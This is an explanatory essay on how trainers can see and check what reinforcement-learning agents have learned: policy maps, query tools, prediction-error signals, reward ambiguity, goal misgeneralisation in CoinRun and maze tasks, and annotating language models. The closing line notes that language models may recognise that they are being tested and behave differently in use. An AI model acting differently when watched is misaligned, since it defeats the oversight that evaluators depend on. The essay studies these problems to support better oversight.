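The people who taught Chuang and colleagues' virtual dog could see its whole policy, because there were only four tiles. For a task that small, a complete and accurate map shows what the agent will do in every state, and anyone who also knows how the environment responds to each action can work out the routes in advance. If the arrow on every tile points home, the dog will get home, whether it has learned to look for its house or just to walk in one direction. Similarly, if all five rows are right in the French quiz, the robot will answer all five questions correctly, whatever it has or hasn't learned about French.

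This guarantee holds only if the map covers every state and includes everything that affects the agent's choice. The map must also show the probability of each action if the agent sometimes acts at random, and the agent must not learn anything more once the map is drawn. Most tasks break at least one of these conditions, and even when a map meets them all, the guarantee applies only to the task the map covers.

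### A map for every pattern of dirt

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, simulated the cleaning robot from Hilpert's earlier study on a grid of 8 by 8 squares. A state consists of the robot's square and a record of which dirt patches it has already cleaned. Each patch is either clean or dirty, so $M$ patches can form $2^M$ patterns, and the number of states is

$$64 \times 2^{M}$$

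An arrow map has room for only one pattern at a time.

| Dirt patches | States | Arrow maps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 5 | 2,048 | 32 |
| 10 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

The study used two patches, so a trainer could check all four maps. Ten patches would produce 1,024 maps, and a trainer who spent five seconds on each would need about 85 minutes. The robot would probably have changed its policy by then. Skipping maps is risky because the robot keeps separate values for every state, so the arrow in a square can be right on 1,023 maps and wrong on the other one.

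*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search an agent's recorded behaviour instead of looking through all of it. Users choose from menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. The software turns these choices into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and finds matching clips in a library of recorded play. In a driving game, for example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts behind another car in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. The menus allow 30,000 queries for this game and almost 11 billion for Frogger. The researchers had noticed their frog sometimes hopping backwards for no apparent reason, and a user could investigate by asking for clips in which the frog hops backwards while the road ahead is clear.

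With a tool that lets people query an agent's behaviour, a trainer could ask for clips in which the cleaning robot leaves the room while there is still dirt on the floor. In one of two user studies, people with some knowledge of AI were better at finding an agent's faults with this tool than with a fixed summary of its behaviour. The other study found that people without such knowledge could understand and write queries.

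A search can find only clips that are in the library, so an empty result doesn't prove that the agent would never behave that way. During training, the software would also have to record new clips as the policy changed.

### Learning that moves no arrow

Even a map of every state can look the same while the agent is learning, as on the four-square lake. Suppose the cleaning robot's values in one square are 0.5 for "left" and 0 for "right". It tries "right" and reaches a square where the best action is worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the value of "right" rises from 0 to 0.45. "Left" still has the higher value, so the arrow still points left. A second try raises the value of "right" to 0.675, and the arrow changes to point right. With a learning rate of 0.1, which Hilpert and colleagues used, the arrow would change only on the eighth try.

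A trainer who sees seven tries without any change could easily conclude that the robot isn't learning. When Hilpert and colleagues went back to the 816 responses from the earlier study, they found several remarks of this kind, such as "It didn't learn anything". They designed a signal called Insight to correct this impression. It averages the size of the agent's recent prediction errors:

$$\text{Insight}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_{t-i}|$$

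Here $N$ is the number of steps in the average, which the researchers set to five. The error $\delta$ at each step is the difference between the value the agent expected from an action and its new estimate after taking it. The new estimate is the reward plus the discounted value of the next action. In the example, the robot expected 0 and the new estimate is 0.9, so the error is 0.9. If the other four errors were zero, the signal would rise to 0.18 while the arrow map stayed the same.

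They tested the signal on a robot that earned 0.5 for each of two dirt patches and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. The signal's largest peaks came in roughly the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rate of reward had visibly increased. After the robot had settled on a route, an arrow map would probably have looked finished, but smaller waves continued in the signal as the value of the exit spread back towards the start.

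Insight was highest on average when the robot hit a vase. Because the robot learned to avoid vases, it had few chances to correct its estimates for hitting them, and each new accident differed greatly from those estimates. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that such peaks could help a teacher work out why a robot avoids a particular corner.

The signal shows how much the agent's estimates are changing, but not whether they are getting better. Because the formula ignores the sign of each error, a mistaken "correct" from the trainer could produce as large a peak as a helpful one. In a task with random rewards, the errors would never disappear, so the signal would stay high even after the agent had learned all it could. Hilpert and colleagues tested Insight only in simulation, so nobody knows whether people would understand it or teach better with it. Some of the people who saw Li and colleagues'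 uncertainty graph may have pressed keys just to lower the bar, and a signal that responds to any surprise could encourage similar behaviour.

For a single square, showing the two values is simpler. A trainer who sees 0.45 beside 0.5 knows that the arrow is about to turn. The agent can also show what it is unsure about through the examples it presents. Habibian and colleagues describe a robot that shows two ways of carrying a chair leg and asks which is better. Both start with the same grasp, which the robot has already learned, but then move the leg to different places, because the robot is unsure where to move it.

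### The same arrows for different goals

In a corridor with the exit at the right-hand end, the display shows the same arrows for an agent that has learned to go right and one that has learned to reach the exit. If someone moves the exit to the left-hand end, the first agent still goes right, away from the exit. "Goal" here means how an agent's behaviour carries over to new situations, which the original map does not show.

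The same problem arises when someone tries to work out an agent's reward from its policy, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. One way to construct them is to give every state an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ and change the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. On the four-square lake, let $\Phi$ be 1 in B and 0 everywhere else, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent now loses 0.9 when it enters B and gains 1 when it leaves. The gain comes one step later, so it is worth 0.9 at the moment of entry, and the two cancel out. The new reward seems to encourage something quite different, but the best action in every square is the same as before.

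Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the action probabilities also stay the same for a fully trained agent that follows a form of the softmax rule. Kang credits economists with showing in 2002 that changes of this kind are essentially the only ones that leave such an agent's probabilities unchanged. Arrows contain less information than probabilities, so they are consistent with more rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a fully optimal policy is consistent with every reward that makes the same actions best in each state.

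This ambiguity is harmless while the task stays the same, because all of these rewards lead to the same actions, but it can cause serious problems when the task changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever a new environment responds differently to an action, a reward that fits all the old behaviour can assign that action any value. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on where an action leads. They suggest reducing the ambiguity by combining data from several environments, and a display can do something similar by redrawing the map with the exit in different places.

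### CoinRun and its successors

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Arrows drawn on the training levels would have looked right, because running to the end and going to the coin required the same moves.

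Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also collect them elsewhere.

Watching the agent play can make a trainer too confident about what it has learned. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent picked it up in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably collected most of those coins only because they were on its path. A trainer who watched a few levels would often have seen the agent collect the coin and might have concluded that it was looking for it.

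Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how common levels that reveal which goal an agent has learned need to be. In one task, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore produce such a mouse. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related general result, that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

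In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training produced a mouse that ignored the cheese unless the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of the mazes. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The researchers also tried methods that concentrate training on the mazes where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible score. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower percentages. They were less reliable in a task with keys and chests, where the best possible score was hard to estimate.

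One of their pictures would also suit a trainer. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, put the cheese in 122 positions, and coloured each square by the reward the mouse earned when the cheese was there. The picture covers 122 versions of the task, while an ordinary arrow map covers one. If only the trainer knows the reward, the software could instead colour each square by whether the mouse reached the cheese.

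Trainers can't reliably guess which goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, and shape tended to matter more than colour. The results don't contradict each other, because the agents and tasks differed, but neither provides a general rule.

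Earlier training can also leave traces that a map of the current task doesn't show. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents to find one object and then another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object didn't have. The second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so a policy display for those mazes could have looked perfect. The old preferences appeared when the researchers put two objects in the same maze, testing 276 pairs. Brown and Young could predict many of the preferences from an agent's training history, so it may help to show trainers what the agent learned before they took over.

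### Where the arrows lead

An arrow shows only the next step. On the four-square lake, a person can trace the rest of the route from the arrows, but this becomes difficult if the ice is slippery or if, as in Racetrack, the next square depends on the car's speed. The numbers behind the arrows don't help much. Once the arrow in C is correct, going right and going down from A are both worth 0.81, so the numbers don't show whether the agent expects to pass through B or C.

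Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, use a similar example to prove that software cannot in general recover an agent's expected path from its action values after training. Their solution is to record the expected path during training. For each action in each state, the agent keeps a "belief map" of the states and actions it expects to follow, with later ones discounted:

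$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ adds one visit to the current state and action, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest value in the next state. The rule has the same form as the update for action values, except that it counts visits instead of reward. For the lake, the finished belief maps for the two moves from A would be:

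| First move from A | A | B | C | D | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Down | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The action value is the sum of each visit multiplied by the reward earned there. The only reward comes from the step out of D, so both totals are 0.81. Yau and colleagues prove that the belief maps and action values always match in this way if both start at zero and the agent stores them in tables.

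A belief map can also explain an agent's mistake. An agent that had learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of past games stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the risk of going over 21. An arrow map would have shown that the agent stopped, but not that it overestimated this risk.

A trainer who wants to know what the agent will do next can run the policy from a chosen state, as PolicyExplainer's trajectory panel does. The result may differ from the belief map, because the agent's expectations can be wrong. The belief map also needs much more memory. With two dirt patches, the cleaning robot has 1,024 state-action pairs, so a complete set of belief maps has about a million entries. With ten patches, the set has about 69 billion. A neural network can approximate the maps, but then the proof no longer applies.

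A trainer may need only a few numbers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that give the probability of reaching the goal after the agent's action and compare it with the probability after the action the user had in mind. A TAMER agent can't provide these probabilities directly, because it predicts only the trainer's next feedback. The designer would have to estimate them by running the agent's policy in a simulator.

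### States that look alike

In Koert and colleagues' sorting task, two objects that looked identical could belong in different boxes because of their weight, which only the robot could sense. A display that listed objects by appearance would have shown the same box for both, which would have been wrong for one of them.

Such hidden inputs can also make a sensible policy look random. Suppose the cleaning robot runs on a battery. In one square, it goes right to the next patch of dirt when the battery is charged and left to the charger when the battery is low. The battery is low on 20% of the robot's visits to that square, so a display based on recorded play shows "right" 80% of the time and "left" 20% of the time, which looks just like exploration. A trainer who marks "left" as wrong could teach the robot to run out of power. Drawing separate maps for a charged and a low battery solves this,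 but it doubles the number of states shown from 256 to 512.

An agent's memory is harder to display. An agent that remembers where it has been might turn left the first time it reaches a junction and right the second time, so no single arrow is correct. If the memory consists of hundreds of numbers inside a neural network, the designer can't draw a map for each combination. Mishra and colleagues mention DRLViz, a tool that displays the memory of such agents, but it is meant for experts. A simpler method is to bring the agent to the same junction by different routes and compare its actions. If they differ, the display could show both arrows and label each with its route. This will reveal only differences between the routes that the designer thinks to test.

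### When a simplified display is wrong

A decision tree with high fidelity can still be wrong in the few states that matter most. At 99% fidelity, PolicyExplainer's tree could be wrong for up to five of its 568 patient states. For the cleaning robot with ten dirt patches, a tree with the same fidelity would be wrong in about 655 states, possibly all of them beside vases.

An obvious improvement is to weight each disagreement by how much it costs:

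$$L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D}\,[\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - Q(s,T(s))\,]$$

Here $D$ is the set of test states, $\pi(s)$ is the agent's action and $T(s)$ is the tree's. This measure would detect a tree that seldom disagrees with a good policy but does so next to a vase. It can fail in training because the action values come from the agent. On the four-square lake, the tree differed from the agent only in C, the one square that needed correcting. The agent's values for the two actions there were 0.56 and 0.55, so the disagreement adds just 0.01 to the sum.

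A safer approach is to use the tree to find a group of states and the real policy for everything the trainer judges. The interface could run the policy on each state the trainer selects, which takes little computation, and warn them if the tree gives a different action. Without this check, a trainer might correct a mistake that exists only in the tree, or approve a rule that the agent doesn't follow.

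### Language models

For a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT, the state is the whole conversation so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token messages. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible conversations to map. Even showing the full policy in a single state would require 50,000 bars, one for each possible next token.

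People who train these models therefore judge samples. An annotator might read two replies to the same question and choose the better one. If one in every 1,000 replies to that question is harmful, two samples have a 0.2% chance of including one, and 100 samples have a chance of about 10%. With 1,000 samples the chance rises to 63%, but few people would read them all.

Grouping the samples could make this more manageable. An interface for replies might work like Kompatscher and colleagues' ring-shaped chart, which let people compare groups of a hopping robot's movements. Software could sort 1,000 replies into groups by meaning, and the annotator could read a few from each and say which group is better. An unusual reply might then stand out as a small group of its own. However, a study of ten people watching short clips of a robot provides little evidence about judging text. Replies take longer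 to read than clips take to watch. Two long answers can also be almost identical except for one wrong number, so the software might group a right answer with a wrong one and apply the annotator's verdict to both.

Annotators could also search for specific events, as people do with ASQ-IT. They might ask for conversations in which a user mentions chest pain and the model doesn't suggest seeing a doctor. This would help them find failures they already suspect, but the software would have to recognise these events in free text, which is harder than checking which lane a car is in.

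A simple comparison also leaves out how much better one reply is than the other. Skalse and colleagues show that, given enough data, one can estimate this gap from how often people choose wrongly, provided they make more mistakes when the two replies are close in quality. The estimate fails if mistakes follow some other pattern, such as when an annotator makes mistakes because a reply is long or technical.

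A display can map a language model's actions in a small, artificial task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that moved around a grid. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached its goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless but still influenced the agent's behaviour. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An arrow map could show the agent's moves towards the key, but it would apply only to the prompt the agent was given, because different instructions would change the state in every square.

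Language models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so the behaviour that annotators see may not match behaviour in use.
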